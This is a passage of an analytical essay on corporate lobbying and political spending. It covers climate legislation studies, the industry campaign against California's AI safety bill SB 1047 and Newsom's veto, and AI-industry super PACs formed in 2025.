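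Brulle had the same difficulty when he traced the donors behind groups that oppose action on climate change, in a study described in Drexel University's *Not Just the Koch Brothers*. Allen, in *Counting Climate Dollars*, objected that Brulle had counted the groups' entire income, about $1.5 billion in 2010, though many of them worked on a wide range of issues. Allen was an officer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group, but the objection is sound, because the groups spent only some unknown part of that income on climate.

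Politicians sometimes targeted individual scientists. In April 2010 Virginia's Republican attorney general, Ken Cuccinelli, used a state law against defrauding taxpayers to demand records from the University of Virginia about Michael Mann, a climate scientist who had worked there. The university fought the demand, and in March 2012 the state's supreme court ruled that the law did not let Cuccinelli demand records from the university. The demand was probably more threatening to Mann and the university than an advertisement, because refusing a lawful demand carries penalties. But it was an official act paid for with public money, so it should not be counted as company spending.

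### Which industries lobbied on climate bills

Federal lobbying reports give a firmer basis for measuring company spending. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched them for terms such as "global warming", "cap and trade" and "fuel economy", and found 64,162 that matched. For each year, he calculated the share of each sector's reports that mentioned climate and counted the same share of its lobbying spending as climate lobbying. He estimated that climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016 totalled more than $2 billion in 2016 dollars, or 3.9 per cent of all federal lobbying spending.

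| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000–2016 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Electric utilities | $554 million | 26% |
| Fossil fuels | $370 million | 18% |
| Transportation | $252 million | 12% |
| 231 smaller industry categories | $628 million | 30% |

The remainder came from other sectors, including environmental groups, which accounted for about 3 per cent. Brulle also found that utilities, fossil-fuel companies, transportation companies and the big business associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

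The $2 billion includes money spent lobbying for climate bills as well as against them. Utilities that burned mostly natural gas expected to gain from a limit on carbon and lobbied for one, while utilities that relied on coal lobbied against it. Some companies joined one coalition that supported legislation and another that opposed it. The political scientist Jacob Grumbach, whose work Brulle discusses, sees this as a hedge by companies that preferred no law but wanted to help write one if it was coming. Brulle's method also treats every report as if it cost the same amount, so it doesn't distinguish a major campaign from a brief mention.

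Companies spent more on climate lobbying when a law looked possible. Lobbying rose from about $58 million in the Congress of 2003–2004 to $443 million in 2007–2008, after Democrats took both chambers, and to $716 million in 2009–2010, when they also held the White House. In 2013–2014 members introduced 234 climate bills, nearly as many as at the peak, but lobbying fell to $229 million because a divided government was unlikely to pass any of them. Brulle did not try to measure whether the spending worked, and he notes that the House passed a major climate bill in 2009 despite the imbalance in money.

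### What share prices reveal about the Waxman–Markey bill

That bill was the American Clean Energy and Security Act, known as Waxman–Markey after its two sponsors. It would have capped the country's emissions and let companies trade permits under the cap, to cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. It failed in the Senate in 2010. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, estimated how much lobbying had reduced its chances of passing.

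They first had to find out which companies stood to gain or lose. A company's public statements are a poor guide, so they used two markets. One was a prediction market, in which people bet on whether Congress would enact a cap-and-trade law. The price of a bet serves as a running estimate of the probability. The other was the stock market. If a company's shares tended to fall whenever the bill's odds rose, investors expected the law to hurt the company. In simplified form:

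effect of the law on a company's value = change in its share price ÷ change in the probability of enactment

Suppose the odds of the bill passing rise from 40 to 50 per cent and a coal company's shares fall by 1 per cent more than the market would explain. A 10-point rise in the odds has reduced the company's value by 1 per cent, so the law itself would reduce it by about 10 per cent. Meng and Rode made this kind of estimate from many such movements. Meng's earlier paper, *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, used the same technique to estimate that the bill would have reduced the value of listed companies by $150 billion.

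Meng and Rode then matched the estimates to lobbying records and found that companies with more to gain or lose spent more. *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) lists General Electric among the expected winners, and Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart among the expected losers. Meng and Rode next fitted the data to a model of lobbying as a contest, in which each company spends according to what it could gain or lose, and each side's spending raises the odds of the outcome it wants. The two sides had spent similar amounts, but the model fitted best if the losers' lobbying was more effective.

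In the model, the bill had a 55 per cent chance of enactment without lobbying and a 42 per cent chance with it. Earlier research had estimated that the emissions the law would have prevented would cause $467 billion in damage. Multiplying that damage by the 13-percentage-point drop in the bill's chances gives an expected cost of about $60 billion from lobbying.

The 55 per cent estimate depends heavily on the model, because nobody observed a Congress without lobbyists. Bettors may have misjudged the odds, and the method works directly only for companies with traded shares, which excludes private ones such as Koch Industries. Meng and Rode also could not determine why companies that stood to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that stood to gain. They may have been better organised, or it may be easier to block a bill in the Senate than to pass one. Even if the estimate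 is right, the bill would have had a 45 per cent chance of failing without any lobbying. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* mentions other common explanations for the failure, including the death of Senator Edward Kennedy, which cost Democrats their 60th vote, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Still, this is a rare attempt to measure how lobbying affected a single bill, and the estimated effect is moderate.

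### Whether the money or the votes came first

Researchers who studied tobacco had trouble telling whether contributions changed votes or went to members who already agreed. Goldberg, Marlon and colleagues (2020), in *Oil and gas companies invest in legislators that vote against the environment*, approached the question through timing. They collected oil and gas contributions to members of Congress from 1990 to 2018, along with each member's score from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates votes from 0 to 100. For each of 14 pairs of consecutive elections, they estimated two equations together:

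later contributions = *a* × earlier contributions + *b* × earlier score

later score = *c* × earlier score + *d* × earlier contributions

If companies reward members who vote their way, a low score should be followed by more money, making *b* negative. If money changes votes, more money should be followed by a lower score, making *d* negative.

Lawmakers' votes predicted later contributions from oil and gas companies in 13 of the 14 pairs. On average, a voting score 10 points lower predicted an extra $1,700 in the next election cycle. The effect was largest in 2016, at $5,400. Contributions predicted later votes in only two pairs. Across all the years, an extra $10,000 predicted a later score only about a tenth of a point lower.

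This is good evidence that oil companies mostly gave to members who already supported them. But the study cannot distinguish members who vote with the industry out of conviction from those who do so in the hope of future donations or to avoid an attack. Goldberg and colleagues could also include only members who stayed in Congress from one election to the next, so the data omit anyone whom opponents had driven out.

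### Bob Inglis and the "No Climate Tax" pledge

Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, is the usual example of a legislator driven out of office over climate change. He had a 93 per cent lifetime rating from the American Conservative Union. On 22 June 2010 he lost a primary runoff to Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, by 71 per cent to 29. Inglis had voted against Waxman–Markey, but he accepted climate science and proposed a tax on carbon dioxide, offset by an equal cut in payroll taxes.

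Reporters at the time mostly emphasised issues other than climate. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go*, written the day before the vote, called Inglis's support for the 2008 bank bailout his "biggest sin" and listed climate among several lesser ones. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010) said that his environmental work had occasionally angered conservatives, but attributed the result to Gowdy's portrayal of him as a Washington insider who had grown too moderate. Inglis had also opposed sending more troops to Iraq and told activists to turn off the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Another race gives the bailout explanation some support. Gresham Barrett, a congressman who had also voted for the bailout, lost the runoff for governor by 30 points on the same day, as The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, 'Bailout Bob' Inglis* pointed out.

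Inglis has given more than one explanation for his defeat. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep. Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*, he blamed his refusal to endorse conspiracy theories about President Obama. Later that year, in an interview carried by the Society of Environmental Journalists, he said that his "most enduring heresy" was saying that climate change was real. Inglis knew what voters told him, but he lost by 42 points, a margin wide enough that all of these grievances could have contributed. There is little sign that company money did. In his long interview for Mother Jones' *Confessions of a Tea Party Casualty*, he talked about talk-show hosts and angry activists but mentioned no spending against him by oil or coal companies.

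Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that David Koch helped fund, organised the pressure on Republicans. In July 2008 it launched the "No Climate Tax" pledge, whose signers promised to oppose climate legislation that would cause a net increase in government revenue. Inside Climate News' *Tax Pledge Adds Another Political Hurdle to U.S. Climate Action* counted more than 530 signers in local, state and national office by late 2010. By 2013, according to Grist's *Koch brothers*, signers included a quarter of senators and more than a third of representatives. On its face, the pledge would have allowed Inglis's plan, which raised no net revenue.

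When PBS asked Tim Phillips, the group's president, whether Republicans who supported green energy did so at their political peril, he said "You do, absolutely", and added that his group had worked hard to make it so (Breslow 2012, *Tim Phillips*). He denied trying to scare anyone and said that the aim was for lawmakers to hear from their constituents. He also said that most big oil companies had accepted cap and trade and that large public companies rarely gave his group money. Phillips had reason to play down corporate backing, but his account fits the divisions that Brulle found within industries.

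The timing weakens the claim that Inglis's defeat silenced other Republicans. Only eight House Republicans had voted for Waxman–Markey in June 2009, a year before Inglis lost. One of them, Mark Kirk of Illinois, said that September, while running for the Senate, that he would vote against the bill there. Inglis's loss cannot have caused that retreat. Five of the eight won re-election to the House in 2010, so members in some districts could vote for the bill and keep their seats. Another Democratic explanation, from Senator Whitehouse's office, is that the *Citizens United* ruling of January 2010 gave fossil-fuel companies the means to intimidate Republicans. The ruling also came after Kirk's reversal, although it could have discouraged members from changing their minds later.

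Much of the change in the party came from new members rather than from members who dropped their support for climate bills. Inside Climate News reported that all but one of the Republicans newly elected to Congress in 2010 doubted the science of global warming. Inglis said that Republicans in Congress were afraid of "being run over by that stampeding crowd". His defeat probably added to the fear, but it was one of several primary upsets that year and came after the party had begun to retreat from climate bills.

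### Washington State's carbon fee

In 2018 oil companies spent openly against Washington State's Initiative 1631, which would have charged large emitters $15 per metric ton of carbon dioxide from 2020. The fee would have risen each year, and the state would have spent the money mainly on clean energy and other environmental projects. Because the initiative was a ballot measure, state law required the committees on each side to name their donors. Readers can therefore tell which measure the money concerned, which they would have to guess from a lobbying report.

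Opponents raised about $31 million, a state record, nearly all of it from oil companies. BP alone gave roughly $13 million. Supporters raised about half as much, from environmental groups and wealthy donors including Bill Gates and Michael Bloomberg. On 6 November 2018 voters rejected the fee by about 57 per cent to 43.

The effect of the industry's spending on the 2018 vote is still uncertain. In 2016, when the industry spent far less, Washington's voters rejected a different carbon tax by an even wider margin, about 59 per cent to 41. The two votes are not directly comparable, because some environmental groups refused to support the 2016 measure, but they suggest that a carbon price would have struggled in 2018 even without the industry's spending. BP said that it favoured carbon pricing in principle but objected to the 2018 measure's exemptions for some of the state's largest emitters.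 In 2021, BP supported a cap on emissions with tradable permits, which the legislature passed.

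## The campaign against California's SB 1047 in 2024

The money spent against SB 1047 is harder to trace than the oil companies' spending in Washington State, but both sides put their arguments in writing, and these can be checked against the bill's drafts. Scott Wiener published an outline for comment in September 2023 and introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten sets of amendments. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records 48 Assembly votes in favour. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

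### What the bill required

No model on the market in mid-2024 met the bill's thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $100 million. The most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing. A company could also come under the bill by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

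The duties concerned "critical harm". The final text defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

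Under the bill, a developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse. Once the model was in use, a senior officer had to send the attorney general a yearly statement assessing its dangers. Developers could not retaliate against employees who reported violations. Companies that rented out enough computing power to train a covered model had to identify their customers. The bill also directed the state to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

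Under the final version, only the attorney general could sue to enforce these duties. A court would consider whether the developer had taken "reasonable care", and could compare its safety protocol with those of developers of similar models. The attorney general could seek damages as well as the penalties described earlier, and could ask a court to order a developer to fix a dangerous flaw before anyone was hurt.

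### Who took sides

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, as outside organisations can in California: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* counts more than 150 opponents, including San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, and reports that they outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a tally by Senate staff. That ratio measures how well each side organised, and supporters pointed instead to polls in which most of the public wanted AI safety rules.

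AI companies disagreed about the bill. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, but more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic supported it, according to Lovely in *Lies and deception*, an account hostile to the bill's opponents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the bill came too early, as Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*. After the August amendments, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, tepidly endorsed it.

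Academics were split too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, backed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Some people on both sides had ties to AI companies or their investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill's loudest opponent, had invested in Li's start-up. Dan Hendrycks, a researcher who contributed to the bill, advised xAI, and his non-profit took money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned that AI could wipe out humanity. These ties are a reason to check each person's claims about the bill, but they don't make those claims wrong.

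Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, agreed that developers should be more accountable. But he objected that the bill's drafters seemed to have only large companies in mind, when public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train models.

### How the opponents campaigned

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) held investments in nearly 100 AI companies. On 19 June it published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview in which one of its partners, Midha (2024), urged Californians to phone their Assembly members before the August vote and to speak up online. Midha opposed any liability for people who build models and wanted tougher enforcement against those who misuse them. The firm also issued an open letter and hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

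Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter signed by dozens of founders. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July, and Andreessen Horowitz answered him on 2 August. Lovely points out that Li attacked the bill in *Fortune* without mentioning Andreessen Horowitz's stake in her company.

The campaign then reached Congress, where Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, wrote to Wiener objecting to the bill. She thought it addressed hypothetical dangers, neglected present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes, and would drive companies out of the state. Wiener replied on 11 August in a letter published as SafeSecureAI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He listed nine other California bills on matters such as deepfakes, election deception and discrimination, and argued that Congress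 had a poor record of passing technology laws.

Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and other California members of Congress also wrote to Newsom. They complained that the bill would make companies follow a federal standards agency's guidance, which did not yet exist. The agency had published a detailed draft but no final version, and the bill that passed required developers only to "consider" such guidance. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, then publicly opposed the bill, citing both Li and the members' letter. OpenAI followed with its own letter, which cited Pelosi and the other members.

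*Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* traces several talking points from Andreessen Horowitz to Li, then to the members of Congress and finally to Pelosi. The repeated mistakes are good evidence that the opponents borrowed from one another, but they don't show that anyone was paid to do so. Google gave heavily to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, and Lofgren's daughter works on its legal team. But members from Silicon Valley would hear from technology companies anyway, and studies of tobacco and oil money found that donors often choose politicians who already agree with them. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* passes on a rumour that Pelosi wanted to deny a victory to Wiener, a potential rival to her daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Wiener later ran for that seat, but the rumour comes from unnamed insiders and doesn't prove why Pelosi opposed the bill.

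### Prison for developers

As of July, the bill required developers to certify their models' risks every year under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator told founders in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The introduction to Midha's interview claimed more narrowly that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the state could lead to jail.

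Wiener called the Y Combinator claim categorically false in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a wrong prediction made in good faith would not count. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (a16z, 2024) that the legal test is wilfulness, but he conceded that Wiener was generally right that perjury requires purposeful conduct.

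Ramaswamy's better argument was that an officer would have to swear to matters of judgement, such as the "magnitude" of harms that a model might reasonably cause. Lawyers would tell the officer to list every conceivable danger, which would cost start-ups money and make the statements less informative. That is a reasonable criticism of the clause, but it does not support Y Combinator's incorrect claim that people could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse.

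Wiener understated the bill's civil liability. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe followed, but the June draft also allowed the attorney general to act on an imminent threat to public safety. Lovely makes a similar mistake when he defends the bill by writing that only people who lied to the government could be held liable. That was true of criminal liability but not civil liability.

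Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly serve any of the listed dangerous purposes. The draft required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty. Ramaswamy quoted that line in his letter but complained that it left the standard vague. The legislature later replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", but the California Chamber of Commerce's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) still described the bill as demanding a guarantee.

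### The shutdown rule and open models

Some developers release a model openly by publishing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can't shut down those copies. Opponents therefore argued that the bill's "kill switch", the requirement that a developer be able to shut a model down fully, would effectively ban open release.

Wiener replied that the rule applied only to models in the developer's control. Ramaswamy disagreed, pointing out that the draft's words about control applied only to derivatives. The draft defined a full shutdown as stopping any of three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model", or "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer".

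He was right about that line, but the same draft counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative. The shutdown rule therefore did not apply to a copy on a stranger's computer, because it was a derivative outside the developer's control. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had proposed the wording, said that downloaded models would contain no kill switch. Wiener was right about the rule's effect, but Ramaswamy had found a drafting flaw that a hostile lawyer might have used. In August the legislature fixed it by changing the second item to a covered model "controlled by a developer".

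Developers of open models had a more serious problem than the kill switch. They had to guard against what other people might do to their models by fine-tuning them with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Above that limit, whoever did the fine-tuning was responsible. The Assembly committee supported the bill but wrote that it was not clear developers could meet this duty. OpenAI advised that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text), were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, while leaked figures indicated that it had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens.

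So an outsider could alter a model with a tiny fraction of the fine-tuning that its original developer had to plan for. A company can watch for this and block it if it sells access through its own servers, but not if it has published the model's weights. The bill required developers to take reasonable care rather than banning them from publishing weights, and it applied only to models larger than any that existed at the time. Still, a developer who could not show that safeguards would survive fine-tuning might have decided to keep its largest models closed. The opponents would have had a stronger case if they had talked more about this risk and less about the kill switch.

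### The burden on start-ups

Wiener told both firms repeatedly that the bill did not cover start-ups, because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy answered that many AI start-ups, including several that Andreessen Horowitz had funded, had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. But the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model, at market rates for rented machines. A start-up could raise $100 million and spend it on salaries, data and several models without meeting the threshold. Midha had asked whether salaries and data would count, and under this wording they did not.

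Ramaswamy was right that the $100 million floor did not apply to fine-tuning. Under the July version of the bill, a company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations counted as a developer, whatever it had paid. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, more than most start-ups could afford. But computing gets cheaper, so a limit based only on operations would catch smaller companies over time. In August the legislature added a $10 million cost floor for fine-tuning.

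Two of Ramaswamy's other points do not match the bill's text. He cited at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations as a sign of how quickly the bill's coverage would spread. But that limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and those three had reached it through their original training. He also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But the main duties fell on a "developer", which meant only someone who trained a covered model from scratch or fine-tuned one beyond the limit.

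Midha predicted that cheaper and more efficient training would soon bring many small developers under the bill. Cheaper computing would help more companies reach 10^26 operations, but the bill's $100 million cost floor would then exclude them. More efficient training would let a company build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which would also keep the model outside the bill. The bill was more likely to miss dangerous small models than to burden harmless ones. From 2027 a state agency could change the operations threshold, but only the legislature could lower the cost floor.

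Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly. Many of them build products on large companies' models, and Ramaswamy warned that they could lose access overnight if a court ordered a shutdown. They would also be hurt if developers stopped releasing large models openly. In his letter, Wiener did not address the risk of losing access, and he treated the concern about open models mainly as a misunderstanding of the kill switch.

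The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever the developer was based. Ramaswamy correctly replied that the text contained no such condition. He concluded that the bill could not apply to companies outside California, because courts presume that state laws apply only within the state. The omission could also have meant that the legislature wanted to cover all developers, and a court would have had to decide.

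### The amendments and who wanted them

Opponents won changes well before August. The original bill exempted developers who could certify, before training, that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. The chamber of commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The Assembly committee agreed and removed the exemption in June, which left every developer of a covered model subject to all of the bill's duties.

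The last two rounds of amendments, on 19 and 22 August, followed many of the opponents' published complaints.

| Subject | July draft | Final bill | Who had objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Yearly statement | Signed under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause | Y Combinator, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Fine-tuned models | Covered at any cost | Covered only above $10 million | Andreessen Horowitz |
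| Shutdown | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" | Andreessen Horowitz, chamber of commerce |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency sets the thresholds with a board's approval | Andreessen Horowitz |
| Safety protocols | Open to public records requests | Exempt from them | Andreessen Horowitz |

The bill also no longer contained any criminal violations, only civil ones, according to the *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill.

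The table shows who complained in public, which is weaker evidence than a record of who negotiated. Andreessen Horowitz raised all six points and still opposed the bill. In July Wiener wrote that neither it nor Y Combinator had ever sent him a detailed proposal. He did work on amendments with Anthropic, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), a news report that the blog meetrajeshwar reposted. Anthropic called the result "substantially improved". This suggests that Anthropic changed the text more by cooperating than Andreessen Horowitz did by being hostile, though that hostility probably made Wiener keener to have at least one large AI company on his side. Anthropic was also asking for looser terms in a bill that would regulate it, so it deserves the same scepticism as the others.

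Some of the final bill's wording was stricter than in earlier versions. The July version banned commercial and public use of dangerous models, and the law firm Foley observed in *California Dreamin SB 1047 AI Innovation* (2024) that the ban's effect on companies' in-house models was unclear. The final bill banned any use of them beyond training, testing and legal compliance. It also required annual outside audits from 2026, whereas the June draft had not required an auditor's certificate until 2028.

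### What the lobbying reports show

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July to September 2024, more than any other organisation. Bloomberg Government's *Google, Oil Companies Boost Lobbying Spending in California* (2024) took the figure from state filings. Most of the money was not spent on SB 1047, though the figure has since been used as evidence of how hard the industry fought the bill.

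The Computer and Communications Industry Association received $7 million of Google's money, and another $2.75 million went to the California Taxpayers Association. CalMatters (2024) found that the two groups together spent $9.7 million on media consultants, and that they ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. The rest is easy to work out:

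$10.7 million − $7 million − $2.75 million = about $950,000

That sum covered more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several state agencies, according to LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024). Google had spent an average of about $261,000 a quarter in the first half of the year, so some of the $950,000 was probably routine. If everything above that average went toward fighting SB 1047, Google spent roughly $690,000 on direct lobbying against the bill that quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because Google was also lobbying on the journalism bills.

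Wiener told LAist that Google's effort in the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company worked more online and on social media. He had good reason to exaggerate the opposition that beat him, so this is strong evidence that Google concentrated on the journalism bills. Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. The legislators had already voted, and none of the money went to Newsom.

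Meta reported nearly $366,000 for the same quarter, and it was also fighting journalism bills. Adding up such reports can count the same money twice. CalMatters (2025) warns that Google's $7 million appears in the state's data both when Google paid the trade association and when the association spent it.

Neither CalMatters nor LAist gives a total for Andreessen Horowitz or for the groups that sponsored the bill, so their figures can't show which side spent more. A small total also wouldn't prove that a company had little influence. One lobbyist who knows the governor well costs far less than a television campaign, and may matter more when one person makes the decision. Much of the opposition also cost very little. Podcasts, open letters and newspaper articles spread the claims about prison and kill switches to a large audience, and most of these don't appear in lobbying reports.

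### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models only by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill's standards did not depend on how people used a model, so a large system would face strict requirements even when it performed basic functions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

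The second objection matches what Midha, Ng and other opponents had been saying for months, that the state should regulate harmful uses and not the models themselves. Supporters answered that a general-purpose model can serve almost any purpose once it is released, so the developer is often the only party able to test it for catastrophic uses beforehand. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the message line by line in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, added that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

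Newsom's veto message differed in part from the industry's case. He did not mention prison, the kill switch or start-ups, and he rejected the argument, popular among the members of Congress, that only Washington should deal with such risks. His complaint about small models suggested wider regulation, which no company had asked for. Wiener found the message contradictory because Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Wiener also said he would have welcomed Newsom's comments while he could still amend the bill.

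Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is the least convincing of his reasons for vetoing SB 1047. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 imposes lighter duties, so he probably objected more to SB 1047's strictness than to its threshold. His objection could reflect his own judgement, the industry's pressure or both.

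Several of the bill's supporters blamed the industry for the veto. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action said it showed the power of a "deep pocketed tech industry". Transformer pointed to Kinney and to Ron Conway, an investor and Democratic donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi. That December, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, said, "I was actually driving the conversation" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). But he was talking about the public debate, and he may have overstated his role in it, as people who have just won tend to do.

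Newsom may have needed little persuading. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, predicted the veto because he thought the governor saw technology as the crown jewel of the state's economy. Kovacevich had lobbied against the bill, but his explanation doesn't depend on secret influence. Newsom also signed more than a dozen other AI bills that month. Wiener had told Lofgren that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents were fighting some or all of the other AI bills then before the legislature, so a governor who did whatever the industry wanted would probably have signed fewer. The campaign clearly gave Newsom political cover, because a veto is easier to defend when Pelosi and a famous Stanford professor have already called for the bill's defeat. Whether he would have signed it without that cover is unknown.

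California's disclosure rules won't settle the question because, as CalMatters explained in 2025, the state does not require anyone to report which officials a lobbyist met or which bills each lobbyist handled. The evidence would have to come from Newsom's calendar, his staff's memos or former aides willing to talk. If his staff had recommended signing the bill and he changed his mind after speaking to Kinney or Conway, the lobbying explanation would look strong. If a memo from the spring, before Andreessen Horowitz began its campaign, raised the same objections as the veto message, that would count heavily against the lobbying explanation.

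## The super PACs formed in 2025 and the threat they made

### The Senate vote of July 2025

After Newsom's veto stopped one state's bill, Republicans in Congress tried in the spring of 2025 to stop such bills in every state. The House version of President Trump's tax and spending bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Federal preemption usually replaces state laws with a national rule, but this ban would have put nothing in their place. According to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), the ban was the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that he found it hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation".

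*Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes how the ban failed. Most Republican governors signed a letter against it, and so did a group of parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Senators softened the ban by making it a condition of federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, such as those protecting children and musicians. Critics replied that states still could not enforce the exempted laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew from the agreement and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it in the early hours of 1 July.

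That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to delete the ban once his deal had collapsed, and Jim Steyer, who runs a children's advocacy group that opposed the ban, said that only hours before the vote it had looked as if it might survive. But the industry still lost, despite support from the White House's technology advisers. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, pointed out that Congress could return to the idea. The next congressional elections were sixteen months away.

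Eight weeks after the vote, a group of AI investors and executives announced a super PAC network with more than $100 million. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, presents the network's spending as a response to the Senate's decision. The timing is consistent with that, and Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, two of the names behind the money, had both supported the ban. But the donors also had another reason to spend on elections, since some of them had just seen it work for the cryptocurrency industry.

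### Fairshake's example

Fairshake is a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies and their investors, and Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, puts the 2024 operation at $260 million. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman who lost California's Senate primary to Adam Schiff. It also opposed Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat sceptical of cryptocurrency, who lost his seat that November.

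Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz*, writes that Fairshake "played a role" in Brown's defeat. No stronger claim seems justified, because Ohio voted for Donald Trump on the same day and any Democrat there would have had a hard race. Whether or not Fairshake decided the race, other politicians could see that two well-known critics of the industry had faced a very rich opponent and were now out of office. A member of Congress with no strong feelings about cryptocurrency could conclude that the subject wasn't worth the risk.

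According to the Tech Oversight Project, Fairshake's advertisements never mentioned cryptocurrency, because the industry's agenda was unpopular. If that is right, Fairshake used whatever message would hurt the candidate, without trying to change voters' minds about cryptocurrency, and relied on other politicians to know why it was attacking.

### Leading the Future

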